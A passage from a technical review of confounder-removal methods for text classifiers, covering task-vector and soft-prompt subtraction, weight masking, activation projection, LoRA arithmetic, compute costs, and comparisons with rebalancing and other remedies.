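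More notably, nearly every value shrank. In the hallucination study, the values for "miserable" and "stupid" fell by more than half, from +0.19 to +0.08 and from +0.22 to +0.09. These words seem relevant to distorted thinking, so subtraction weakened legitimate evidence too. The small linear model used earlier predicts such a loss when the source vector has picked up some of the content. Shrinking all the values by the same proportion would not change the ranking of texts, so the gain in robustness must come from the smaller differences in how much each value shrank.

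SHAP measures a word's effect on the answer, so it cannot show whether the source was erased. In the two-dimensional example, it would give the same values for the "cancelled" classifier and the "erased" one.

### Testing reliance by leaving data out

One can also measure reliance by changing the training data. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, use tissue images from many medical centres to study classifiers that identify types of cancer. Their test has three steps:

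1. Train a model without any images from one centre and measure its error on that centre's images of each cancer type.
2. Train another model that lacks only one cancer type from that centre, and measure its errors on the same images.
3. Take the rise in error for the missing type and subtract the average rise for the types that were included.

A model that relies on a centre's scanner or staining will tend to mistake the missing type for one it has seen from that centre. In an invented example, if the error rose from 20% to 60% for the missing type and fell from 25% to 10% for the others, the score would be 0.40 − (−0.15) = 0.55. A score near zero indicates little reliance. Kheiri and colleagues report substantial dependence on the centre.

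To test a subtraction method this way, one would have to repeat the whole procedure, including training the confounder vector, on each version of the data. The test would also require at least three hospitals, because with only two, removing one would leave no difference between hospitals to learn.

### Finding the confounder in particular weights

If a few weights stored most of a model's information about the confounder, one could disable only those weights. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, using BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa. The task was to detect dementia from speech transcripts, and the confounder was the speaker's gender.

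The Dual Filter method fine-tunes one copy of the model to predict dementia and another to predict gender. The gender copy is trained only on healthy speakers, so it can't use signs of dementia to predict gender. The method then finds the weights that changed most in each copy and masks some of them, setting them to zero in the dementia classifier. The mask can cover the weights that changed most in both copies, those that did so only in the gender copy, or both of these sets. Unlike subtraction, masking doesn't depend on which gender is coded as Z = 1, but it also deletes whatever those weights contributed before fine-tuning.

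The clearest result comes from 290 people's descriptions of a picture, with training at α = 0.2 and testing at α = 5. Before masking, the classifier's false positive rates for men and women differed by 0.23. Masking 10% of the weights, all among those that changed most in both copies, reduced the difference to 0.03, while AUPRC fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Masking all the weights that changed most in the gender copy worked less well under the shift, which suggests that some of them also help to detect dementia.

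The dementia and gender tasks share weights. In the lower layers, the weights that changed most for each task overlapped mainly in the attention matrices. In the upper layers, they overlapped more in the feed-forward parts, which process each position separately, and the overlap jumped in the last layer. Sheng and colleagues found that an earlier method of masking only the output layer was not enough to remove the bias.

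The experiments are small. Each setting needed 750 examples, so most of the 290 transcripts must have been used more than once, and the paper acknowledges that these duplicates may weaken its findings. A smaller gap in error rates also doesn't show that the model can no longer recognise gender, because BERT could already have been able to do so before fine-tuning, using weights that barely changed. Probing the masked model would help to show whether it still can.

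*NegMerge* (2024), a method for making models forget, selects weights differently. It fine-tunes several models on the material to be forgotten, keeps only the weight changes that have the same sign in all of them, and subtracts the average of those changes. For a hospital vector, this could filter out noise from individual training runs, but it would not filter out symptoms if every run learned to use them as clues to the hospital.

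### Removing a direction from the activations

Another approach leaves the weights alone and edits the activations directly. Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, take examples with the same label, such as pictures of waterbirds, and compute the difference in average activations between the common group (on water) and the rare one (on land). With r as that difference scaled to length 1, they replace each activation x with

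x − r(r·x)

which removes all movement along r. This is a projection, so there is no λ to choose and no risk of overshooting along that direction.

In the two-dimensional example, the difference between the hospitals for notes with the same diagnosis is (3.22, 6). Projecting it out moves every positive note to (0.78, −0.42) and every negative note to (−0.78, 0.42), whichever hospital it came from. Sensitivity is zero and a probe can only guess the hospital, so the projection erases the confounder. It also reduces the log-odds gap between positive and negative notes from 2 to 1.55, because the removed direction is not at right angles to the task direction.

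Real activations may spread the confounder over several directions, and the results were mixed. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, with average accuracy in brackets, for the better of two choices of class where Gupta and colleagues tried two:

| Dataset (label, confounder) | Before | One direction removed throughout | A separate direction removed at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
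| Waterbirds (bird type, background) | 62.5% (89.4%) | 76.5% (94.1%) | 84.0% (92.5%) |
| CelebA (blond hair, gender) | 47.8% (94.9%) | 64.8% (94.2%) | 62.2% (93.5%) |
| UTKFace (gender, age) | 74.3% (84.5%) | 79.7% (88.2%) | 51.0% (74.4%) |

On UTKFace, removing a separate direction at each layer lowered the worst-group score by 23 points and the average by 10. Age and gender may share directions in this dataset, or removing so many directions may have damaged the model in general. Gupta and colleagues' results on a language dataset can't be trusted, because their table lists the same starting scores for it as for CelebA and one worst-group score higher than the average, which is impossible.

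They did not train probes on the edited activations either, so it is unknown whether the confounder was still detectable. But the gains on Waterbirds and CelebA show that a direction computed from simple averages can account for much of a classifier's reliance on the confounder.

### After a new shift or further training

Cancelling the confounder is enough if only P(Y|Z) changes, but it can fail if the notes themselves change. Suppose Hospital B redesigns its headers, and the hospital vector's contribution drops from 4 to 2 while the classifier's own reliance stays at 1.61. At λ = 0.40, subtraction now removes only 0.80 and leaves 0.81. The two would still cancel if both had dropped by half, but they might not change together. Erasing the old traces would avoid this failure, though the new headers could still affect the answer in another way.

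*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that language models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't contain it. It attributes this partly to syntax that the data shares with the forgotten content. If the same holds for confounders, fine-tuning on clinical notes would be likely to bring a forgotten confounder back, because a hospital's notes share templates and stock phrases whatever the diagnosis.

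How lasting the changes are depends on the method. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compared the internals of language models before forgetting, after forgetting, and after relearning. With some methods, relearning largely reversed the internal changes. With methods based on gradient ascent, the activations did not fully return to their original state. This does not necessarily favour gradient ascent, which badly damaged CLIP, because lasting changes can include damage to the model.

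Neither Ding nor Sheng and colleagues trained their corrected classifiers further to see whether the reliance came back. Its return alone would prove little, because training at α = 5 rewards any classifier for using the hospital. One would have to compare how quickly the reliance returned with how quickly it developed in a classifier that had not previously relied on the hospital.

*Unmerge* (2026), a paper on forgetting, offers a suitable standard for that comparison. It judges an edited model by how closely it matches one retrained without the data to be forgotten. The equivalent for a confounder would be a classifier trained at α = 1, where the hospital doesn't predict the diagnosis. That classifier's activations might still reveal the hospital, because the pretrained model could already recognise it, so requiring a probe to do no better than chance would be too strict. It would be fairer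 to require that the hospital be no easier to detect in the edited model, and that reliance on it return no faster, than in the classifier trained at α = 1.

If the reliance returned, one could train a new confounder vector and subtract that too. But the survey *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024) cites work that found subtracting task vectors potentially unstable over several rounds of forgetting, so this may not be safe to repeat indefinitely. With a soft prompt, one could instead discard the prompt and train a new one on the same frozen model.

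## How much cheaper is this than full fine-tuning?

A soft prompt has over a thousand times fewer parameters than even a small language model, so it takes little storage and reduces the memory needed for training. It reduces training computation much less, though, and each prediction takes slightly more computation.

### Parameters, memory and storage

GPT-2 represents each token by 768 numbers, so a prompt of 100 vectors has 100 × 768 = 76,800 parameters, about 0.06% of the model's 124 million.

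LoRA saves parameters by training a low-rank update to a weight matrix instead of the matrix itself. A 4096 × 4096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 update to it is the product BA of a 4096 × 8 matrix B and an 8 × 4096 matrix A, which together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Llama 2 has attention matrices of this size in each of its 32 layers, so adapting two per layer means training 4.2 million parameters, again about 0.06% of the model.

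Training needs extra memory for every parameter that changes. AdamW, the training algorithm that Sheng and colleagues used, keeps two running averages per trained parameter in addition to its gradient. At 4 bytes per number, that makes 12 bytes. For GPT-2, with LoRA on two attention matrices per layer, the amounts are:

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 | Prompt of 100 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
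| Trained parameters | 124 million | 295,000 | 76,800 |
| Gradients and running averages | 1.5 GB | 3.5 MB | 0.9 MB |
| One stored task vector | 500 MB | 1.2 MB | 0.3 MB |

The memory savings grow with the size of the model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, full fine-tuning needs 96 GB for gradients and running averages, while a prompt of 100 vectors with 4,096 numbers each needs 5 MB. But all three methods must also hold the model in memory, along with the activations for each text. A prompt adds 100 positions to every text, so the activations take more memory.

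Storage matters most to people who keep many vectors. Zeng and colleagues point out that a full task vector is as large as the model, and that loading 72 fine-tuned versions of a small CLIP model while also training the scaling factors can take more than 200 GB. They compress a collection of vectors into a smaller set of mixtures, and kept up to 97% of the original performance with a quarter as many vectors. Someone who wants to correct one classifier for one hospital effect has only two vectors and gains little from this compression.

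### Two training runs

Correcting a classifier usually takes two training runs, one for the classifier and one for the confounder vector, while an uncorrected classifier takes one. Song and Zheng define model merging as combining models without additional training, which is accurate when the vectors already exist.

A hospital with several classifiers might be able to train one confounder vector and use it for all of them. PA allows this in principle because it trains the confounder vector from the initial prompt, so classifiers for ten diagnoses would need eleven training runs. HyPA would need twenty because it trains a confounder vector around each finished task prompt. Sharing could work badly, because a confounder vector can pick up symptoms of whichever diagnosis is linked to the hospital in its training data. Ding, Sheng and colleagues trained each confounder vector on the same texts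 as the classifier it was meant to correct.

Freezing the model reduces the computation per run by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of trained parameters. Training on a token takes three steps that require roughly equal computation: running the model forward, computing gradients for the activations, and computing gradients for the weights. Prompt tuning skips the last step but still needs the other two in every layer, because the prompt enters before the first layer and the error is measured after the last.

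The longer input then cancels much of the reduction in compute. If each step takes one unit of compute per token, full fine-tuning on a 256-token text takes 3 × 256 = 768 units, and prompt tuning with a 100-token prompt takes 2 × (256 + 100) = 712, only 7% less. For texts shorter than 200 tokens, prompt tuning takes more compute than full fine-tuning. LoRA also skips most of the weight gradients but doesn't lengthen the input, so it takes about 512 units for the 256-token text.

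Linearised training is more expensive because the software has to compute a derivative alongside every operation. For running a linearised model, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues give the same estimate as Yoshida and colleagues, two to three times the usual time. Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, say that linearising doubles the cost of both training and inference (running the finished model). Neither estimate is specifically for soft prompts. If doubling is about right, one pass over a 256-token text costs:

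| | Task vector | Confounder vector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without correction | 712 | – | 712 |
| PA | 712 | 712 | 1,424 |
| HyPA | 712 | 1,424 | 2,136 |
| LoRA, both vectors | 512 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Full fine-tuning, both vectors | 768 | 768 | 1,536 |

By this estimate, HyPA takes about 40% more computation than ordinary task arithmetic on all the weights, and three times as much as an uncorrected prompt. The estimate leaves out some computation, such as the extra attention in longer texts, and assumes that every method needs the same number of passes through the data. That assumption may matter more than anything in the table. Sheng and colleagues trained each prompt for 100 passes, but if full fine-tuning needed only 20, each run would take about a fifth of the computation it would take with 100.

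HyPA's linearised stage could be trained with much less compute. Its formula, f(x; P_t) + τ·g(x), uses gradients at a fixed prompt P_t, so g(x) doesn't change during training. One could compute g(x) once for each text, store it, and then train τ as an ordinary logistic regression with 76,800 inputs. Computing the gradients in the second stage would then take one pass through the texts instead of 100. Storing them would take about 3 GB for 10,000 texts, compared with about 5,000 GB if all of GPT-2's weights were used. This would be an advantage of having few parameters, but Sheng and colleagues list 100 passes for the confounder vector too, and report no training times.

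Sommariva and colleagues' method, DELTA, trains an ordinary model to match the internal activations of a linearised one, so that its task vectors combine almost as if the model were linear. The finished model runs at normal speed and, in their tests, did better than the linearised model. Training still takes a lot of compute because both models have to be trained together.

### Running the classifier and changing λ

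Subtraction in the weights does not increase the compute needed for a prediction, because the corrected model has the same number of weights as the original. A LoRA update also requires no extra compute if one adds it to the weights beforehand.

A soft prompt makes every input longer. With 100 vectors, a 256-token note takes up 356 positions, and a 50-token comment triples to 150. In GPT-2, the added computation can be much smaller than these lengths suggest, because the prompt's internal vectors are the same for every note and the software can compute them once. After that, the only extra work is for each token of the note to attend to 100 additional positions.

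Prompts save storage for someone who runs many classifiers. Ten corrected versions of GPT-2 take up 5 GB, while ten prompts and one shared model take up about 0.5 GB. LoRA saves a similar amount if its updates are kept separate from the model's weights, but each prediction then takes a little more computation.

Trying a new λ with any of these methods requires no training, only multiplying the confounder vector by a different number and running the classifier on held-out texts again. Sheng and colleagues used 70% of the texts in the smaller datasets for training and held out 10%. With that split, testing 21 values of λ would take less than 1% of the computation of two training runs. Methods that make the correction during training, such as DANN, have to train a new model for each correction strength.

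### Subtracting one LoRA update from another

LoRA stores each weight change as two matrices, which makes it easy to subtract the wrong thing. Write B_t and A_t for the matrices trained on the diagnosis and B_c and A_c for those trained on the hospital. The correct update is the difference between the products:

B_tA_t − λB_cA_c

Subtracting the matrices separately and then multiplying them gives

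(B_t − λB_c)(A_t − λA_c) = B_tA_t − λB_tA_c − λB_cA_t + λ²B_cA_c

The two middle terms each combine half of one update with half of the other, and no training run produced them. The last term is worse because its positive sign adds the hospital's update to the model, when the aim was to subtract it.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose that the diagnosis changes only the top-left entry of a 2 × 2 weight matrix, with B_t = (1, 0) as a column and A_t = (1, 0) as a row. The hospital changes only the bottom-right entry, with B_c = (0, 1) and A_c = (0, 1). At λ = 1:

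| | Top row | Bottom row | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis update | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Hospital update | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Products subtracted (correct) | 1, 0 | 0, −1 | 2 |
| Both matrices subtracted | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1 |
| B subtracted, A added | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 1 |

Subtracting both matrices leaves +1 in the bottom-right entry, where it should be −1. Subtracting B while adding A corrects that sign, but the two entries that should be zero are still nonzero.

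The correct result has rank 2, although each update had rank 1. In general, the difference between two updates of rank r can have a rank of up to 2r, so it may not fit into a LoRA module of the original size. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) averages several LoRA updates exactly by stacking the A matrices on top of each other and placing the B matrices side by side, with each B matrix multiplied by its own factor. The same method works for subtraction if the factor for B_c is −λ. Two rank-8 updates of a 4096 × 4096 matrix then take 131,072 numbers, which is 0.8% of the full matrix.

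*Latent Merger* (2026) includes a way to return to the original rank by computing the full combined update and keeping only its r strongest directions. This could be risky when removing a confounder. At λ = 0.5, the correct result in the example has 1 in the top-left entry and −0.5 in the bottom-right. The best rank-1 approximation keeps the 1 and discards the −0.5, which was the whole correction.

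Experimental results differ on how much harm the mixed terms do when people add or average updates. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that combining the A and B matrices separately lowers performance by more than 10% on average. Part of such a loss can come from scale. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that averaging the matrices of two modules gives each original update a weight of a quarter instead of the correct half.

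*Mostly Reading* (2026) corrected for this. The mixed terms still lowered scores by about ten points on eight image tasks, but did not clearly harm modules that had each learned a document. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) found gains from both exact averaging and averaging the matrices separately, though it used them on different pairs of modules. These results don't show that subtracting the matrices separately is safe, because averaging keeps the sign of every update.

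The problem disappears if both updates have the same A. Then B_tA − λB_cA = (B_t − λB_c)A, which is exact and has rank at most r. Both modules could use the same random A and train only B, which would also halve the number of trained parameters when the weight matrix is square. But each module would have less freedom to learn its task.

### What arithmetic on small modules achieved

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test of this arithmetic in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*. They reversed the sign of only one LoRA matrix, B, because reversing both changes nothing, since (−B)(−A) = BA. They also tested (IA)³, an even smaller kind of module that learns to rescale some of the model's activations.

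They repeated the toxicity experiment of Ilharco and colleagues on GPT-2 Large, training each kind of module on toxic comments and subtracting it from the original model:

| | Toxic texts | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.8% | 16.44 |
| Full fine-tuning subtracted | 2.0% | 16.94 |
| (IA)³ subtracted | 0.9% | 16.92 |
| LoRA subtracted | 0.1% | 16.67 |

LoRA removed the most toxicity and did the least damage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smaller modules are less likely to disrupt unrelated abilities because they change fewer parameters. LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning is less certain than it appears in the table, because Ilharco and colleagues had reduced toxic texts to 0.8% with full fine-tuning of the same model. That is eight toxic texts in 1,000, compared with one (0.1%) for LoRA.

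This experiment subtracts a single module from the original weights, so the mixed terms don't arise. They do arise when Zhang and colleagues combine two modules, because the method adds the A matrices together and the B matrices together. In one test, they further trained Alpaca-LoRA, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, on toxic answers and then subtracted the change. The share of toxic answers to 100 toxic instructions fell from 20% to 6%. Helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4, rose slightly on those instructions and fell slightly on normal ones, from 7.87 to 7.63. The toxic module started from the Alpaca module, so their A matrices may have stayed similar, which would keep the errors small.

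Combining modules by arithmetic was less accurate than training on all the data together. Zhang and colleagues split several datasets into two parts with different label proportions, trained a LoRA module on each part, and combined the two. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the separate modules scored 72.2% and 69.0%, the combination 75.8%, and a module trained on both parts 79.8%. On MNLI, a larger test of the same kind, combining the modules raised accuracy only to 73.5%, compared with 87.1% for training on both parts. The second training run can therefore be worth the extra compute when the data are available.

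The main evidence on using LoRA against confounders is Ding's work with Llama 2. Subtracting task vectors improved scores on two of three datasets when the link between confounder and label was reversed in the test data, but lowered them when the link stayed the same.

### HyPA against arithmetic on all the weights

Sheng and colleagues compared HyPA with Task Arithmetic (TA) and Hybrid Task Arithmetic (HyTA), the equivalents of PA and HyPA that train all the weights for both vectors. They plotted each method's average AUPRC across the test values of α against its number of trained parameters, using the same five datasets and five random seeds. They describe HyPA's performance as comparable to that of TA and HyTA, with far fewer trained parameters. For GPT-2, HyPA trains 76,800 parameters per vector instead of 124 million, about 1,600 times fewer.

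That is a strong result for storage and training memory. Sheng and colleagues say that HyPA also needs less computation than full-parameter methods, but give no measurements of time or memory to support this. For texts of 256 tokens, the estimate above suggests that HyPA would take only 7% less computation than HyTA and more computation than TA.

Classifiers with very different slopes can have the same average AUPRC, so comparable averages don't mean comparable robustness. Comparing the slopes and the scores at the reciprocal α would show whether the small prompts remove as much reliance on the confounder as full-parameter subtraction does.

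The comparison also leaves out LoRA, which may compete better with HyPA on efficiency than full fine-tuning does. On GPT-2, a rank-8 LoRA update would have about four times as many parameters as the prompt, but still only 0.24% as many as the model. By the same estimate, training both LoRA vectors would take less than half the computation of HyPA as Sheng and colleagues ran it, and the corrected classifier would need no extra input positions.

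## What must be known before subtracting, and do other remedies work better?

DAPPER, PA and HyPA all require someone to name the confounder in advance and label the training texts for it. Records already show which hospital each note came from, but someone has to read comments to label whether they mention Black identity. Comparing the rate of positive examples in the two labeled groups then gives the direction of the correlation. New texts don't need confounder labels, because the corrected classifier uses only the text.

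How the labels came about also matters. Tan and colleagues consider an unobserved factor that affects both the label and the source, such as local poverty affecting both illness and the choice of hospital. If the illness determines what the note says, predictions should be unrelated to the hospital among notes with the same label, which is the goal Sheng and colleagues set for HyPA. If instead the text determines the label, as when annotators judge a comment, predictions should be unrelated to the source overall. When the rate of positive labels differs between sources, an accurate classifier can't meet both goals.

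### Choosing λ before the shift happens

A fixed λ of 1 needs no further data, but it helped Llama 2 in only three of Ding's six settings. Averaging the best λ values from other datasets worked much better, but it requires other datasets with labelled confounders and a separate search for each model, since RoBERTa and Llama 2 needed very different values. Ding acknowledges that the estimate can fail if a new dataset responds differently to subtraction. Any bias in the averaged values also biases the estimate, and for Llama 2 those values were too high, so too much was subtracted.

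Sheng and colleagues choose λ by the AUPRC of the weaker confounder group on held-out texts. To see what this rule costs, they compared it with an "oracle" that picks the λ with the best Adjusted Integral on the test data. These are the results on SHAC at α = 5:

| | Adjusted Integral, held-out rule | Adjusted Integral, oracle | AUPRC at reciprocal α, held-out rule | AUPRC at reciprocal α, oracle |
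|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| LinPA | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| HyPA | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

HyPA has the best (lowest) Adjusted Integral under both rules, so its lead doesn't depend on which rule chooses λ. But the choice of λ matters about as much as the choice of method, because PA with the oracle's λ does slightly better than HyPA with the held-out rule. All these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. The oracle optimises an average over many shifts, which can come at the expense of the severe one, as in LinPA's fall from 0.67 to 0.53.

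Much of the information the oracle uses is available in practice. Held-out texts with labels for both diagnosis and hospital can be resampled to any α, as researchers do with test sets. For example, 600 balanced texts at α = 5 include 50 positives from the hospital with few positives and 50 negatives from the other, which is enough for a set of 120 texts at α = 0.2. One could then choose the λ with the highest worst-case AUPRC over a range of α, without predicting which shift will occur. This works only if each hospital's positive and negative notes keep looking the same, but all these tests rely on the same assumption.

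Tan and colleagues recommend this kind of stress test before a classifier goes into use, but to judge the classifier rather than to set λ. Neither Ding nor Sheng and colleagues chose λ this way, and Sheng and colleagues list a better selection rule as future work.

### What the other remedies do

The simplest alternative is to rebalance the training data so that the confounder no longer predicts the label. Downsampling discards texts from the overrepresented combinations of label and source, and upsampling repeats texts from the rare ones. If labels and sources are each evenly split, downsampling until all four combinations are equally common keeps 2/(1+α) of the data, or a third at α = 5.

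Ding's DistMatch equalises the positive rates by adding texts. It can repeat existing texts, make small random changes to their words (EDA), have a language model rephrase them, or blend two texts' internal representations and their labels (mixup).

Backdoor adjustment leaves the data alone and gives the classifier the hospital as an extra input during training. The classifier can then learn the hospital's effect from that input and has less need of the headers. For a new note, it makes one prediction for each possible hospital and averages them:

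P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) · P(z), summed over the values of Z.

In the earlier worked example, the classifier's log-odds were c + 1.61·Z. A positive note with c = 1 gets a probability of 93% if it comes from Hospital B and 35% if it comes from Hospital A. Backdoor adjustment averages the two, so the note gets 64% at either hospital. A negative note with c = −1 gets 65% and 7%, which average to 36%. The adjustment needs confounder labels for the training texts but not for new ones.

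Five other methods appear in the comparisons:

- GroupDRO concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It needs group labels.
- JTT ("just train twice") trains a model briefly, then trains again with more weight on the examples it got wrong. Training needs no confounder labels.
- DFR freezes a trained model except for its last layer and retrains that layer on a small balanced set, which needs labels for both diagnosis and confounder.
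- IRM looks for internal features for which the same final classifier is the best one in every source. It needs source labels.
- DANN, the method described earlier that tries to hide the source inside the model, also needs source labels.

GroupDRO depends heavily on how one defines the groups. At α = 5 in a balanced dataset, a classifier that uses only the hospital is wrong on one sixth of the notes from each hospital, so neither hospital has a higher error rate for GroupDRO to correct. If the groups are combinations of hospital and diagnosis, the same classifier is wrong on every note in two of the four groups. Tan and colleagues define the groups by source alone, which may explain why GroupDRO did no better than ordinary training in their tests.

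DANN can remove information about the diagnosis while hiding the hospital. If one hospital has many more positives, features that accurately predict the diagnosis also help identify the hospital. Tan and colleagues also tested CDANN, a variant that takes the label into account, but it did no better.

### Ding's comparison

Ding compared DAPPER with several of these remedies on the three datasets, at training α of 0.2 and 5. The table gives averages over the six settings. The logistic regression uses Sentence-BERT, a pretrained model that turns each text into a fixed list of numbers:

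| | AUPRC at training α | AUPRC at reciprocal α | Absolute slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, uncorrected | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.168 |
| RoBERTa, DAPPER | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.088 |
| RoBERTa, DistMatch with mixup | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.080 |
| RoBERTa, MMD | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.054 |
| RoBERTa, GroupDRO | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.132 |
| RoBERTa, DANN | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.247 |
| Llama 2, uncorrected | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.119 |
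| Llama 2, DAPPER | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.121 |
| Logistic regression, uncorrected | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.108 |
| Logistic regression, backdoor adjustment | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.080 |
| Logistic regression, DistMatch with mixup | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.047 |

DistMatch with mixup scored higher than DAPPER at the reciprocal α in all six RoBERTa settings, even though Ding gave DAPPER an advantage by choosing its λ using the test results. Some of the improvement came from mixup itself. As a control, Ding used mixup to create four new examples from every text without equalising the positive rates, which scored 0.73. With plain repetition, all of the improvement came from rebalancing. Repeating every text scored 0.55, slightly below the uncorrected model, while repeating texts to equalise the rates scored 0.71.

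Llama 2 with DAPPER has the highest score at the reciprocal α, but Ding did not run any of the competing methods on Llama 2. Part of its lead comes from the model, which scored 0.74 without any correction. It also loses much more at the training α. On distorted thinking with a training α of 0.2, DistMatch raised the logistic regression's score from 0.59 to 0.69 at the reciprocal α and lowered it from 0.89 to 0.86 at the training α. DAPPER's gain for Llama 2 was 1.5 times as large, but its loss was ten times as large.

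Ding concludes that rephrasing by a language model did not help much, but the summary understates its effect. For the logistic regression at the reciprocal α, it lists a gain of only 1.4% because it compares an average for distorted thinking alone with a baseline averaged over all three datasets. On distorted thinking, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.73, or about 12%. Repeating texts still did better, at 0.76.

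Backdoor adjustment also looks better on closer inspection. It reduced the logistic regression's average absolute slope by only 26%, but the signed slopes tell a different story:

| Logistic regression | Training α | Distorted thinking | Hate speech | SHAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.2 | −0.216 | −0.139 | −0.083 |
| | 5 | 0.079 | 0.067 | 0.064 |
| Backdoor adjustment | 0.2 | −0.149 | −0.049 | −0.028 |
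| | 5 | −0.173 | −0.044 | −0.035 |

If a classifier ignores the source, its slope should depend little on which source had more positives in training. The slopes for the two training sets differ by 0.22 on average before the adjustment and by only 0.01 afterwards. The remaining slope is nearly the same for both, so it probably comes from the texts themselves, for instance because positive texts are easier to recognise in one source. A slope of zero is therefore not always the right target.

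By the same calculation, the gap between RoBERTa's two slopes falls from 0.34 to 0.18 with DAPPER and to 0.16 with DistMatch and mixup. Neither comes close to what backdoor adjustment achieves for the simpler model.

That success did not carry over to a fine-tuned network. When Tan and colleagues applied backdoor adjustment to BERT with default settings, accuracy on the worst subgroup of SHAC was 0.52 when the link was reversed, versus 0.83 with ordinary training. They left the method out of their main comparison because it was not designed for networks trained end to end.

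### The fairest test of the rivals

Tan and colleagues ran the most even-handed comparison. Every method used BERT and got 16 random trials to find good settings, chosen by worst-group accuracy on held-out data, followed by five runs with those settings. The table gives accuracy on the worst subgroup when the link between confounder and label is reversed. In three datasets the confounder is the source of the text, and in the other three it is sex, mention of Black identity, or genre:

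| | Source as confounder | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Downsampling | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Upsampling | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| LISA | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| DFR | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| IRM | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Dual Filter | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| JTT | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| GroupDRO | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| DANN | 0.57 | 0.34 |

LISA blends pairs of examples that share either a label or a source, but not both. The four methods that clearly beat ordinary training all balance the data in some way. Discarding texts worked better on average than repeating them, even though it left BERT with fewer training texts. Dual Filter, the weight-masking method described earlier, gained little.

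Tan and colleagues' comparison did not include task arithmetic. Sheng and colleagues compared HyPA with GroupDRO, JTT, DFR, IRM and DANN, and report that HyPA had a higher average AUPRC on nearly all of their five datasets. But they don't say how they tuned the other methods or which model they used for them, and they left out rebalancing, the strongest remedy in Tan and colleagues' comparison.

Four datasets appear in both papers, with the same labels and confounders, so a rough comparison is possible. Tan and colleagues also report AUPRC under a reversed link. Their training α was about 0.25 and their test α about 4, a slightly milder shift than the 0.2 and 5 for HyPA:

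| | SHAC | MIMIC | Hate speech | Civil Comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, HyPA | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| BERT, DFR | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| BERT, upsampling | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| BERT, downsampling | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The five methods that Sheng and colleagues chose for comparison average between 0.65 and 0.70 on BERT, so HyPA matches or beats all of them. Both kinds of rebalancing beat HyPA on every dataset. Some of their lead could come from the milder shift or from training all of BERT's weights instead of a prompt. Training a prompt on rebalanced texts would show how much, but Sheng and colleagues don't report doing this.

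### If the data can be rebalanced, why subtract?

In the experiments by Ding, Sheng and colleagues, every training text was labeled for both the diagnosis and the confounder. With both labels, it is usually possible to rebalance the texts and retrain. For example, in Ding's training set at α = 5, discarding 320 of the 360 negatives from the source with few positives leaves 480 texts, with a positive rate of 50% in both sources. Rebalancing takes one training run instead of two and avoids the risk of choosing the wrong λ or sign.

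Sheng and colleagues defend subtraction on the grounds that it can correct a finished classifier without changing how it was trained. This matters when a hospital has bought a classifier or can no longer use the original notes for privacy reasons. A confounder vector could then have an advantage over rebalancing, because training it requires only notes labelled by hospital, while rebalancing also requires diagnosis labels. But the experiments didn't test this use. A user would still need to know which hospital had more positives in the original training data, and would need some notes with both labels to choose λ. DFR could use those same notes to retrain the last layer.

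Subtraction may also help when a combination of label and source is too rare for resampling. At α = 50, downsampling a balanced dataset would keep only 4% of it, and if one hospital had no positives, resampling could not equalise the rates. Tan and colleagues suggest trying backdoor adjustment or DAPPER when there are too few new labelled data to subsample. But there is little evidence for DAPPER under such strong confounding, because Ding's experiments stop at a training α of 5.

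The other advantage is that λ remains adjustable. Ding cites this as a reason to use DAPPER even though it performs worse when nothing shifts. A hospital can subtract less if it expects the old correlation to continue, or more if it expects the correlation to disappear. A rebalanced classifier has no such setting, although a hospital that knows the new positive rates could use them to correct the classifier's outputs.

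### Prompt tuning without confounder labels

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, avoid labelling the confounder by hand. Their method, DPT, trains soft prompts for CLIP on images. It first asks CLIP to guess the confounder by comparing each image with short descriptions, such as a bird in a forest and a bird on water. It then gives each group of images, defined by class and guessed confounder, a weight proportional to

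(1/N) · exp[η(1 − p)]

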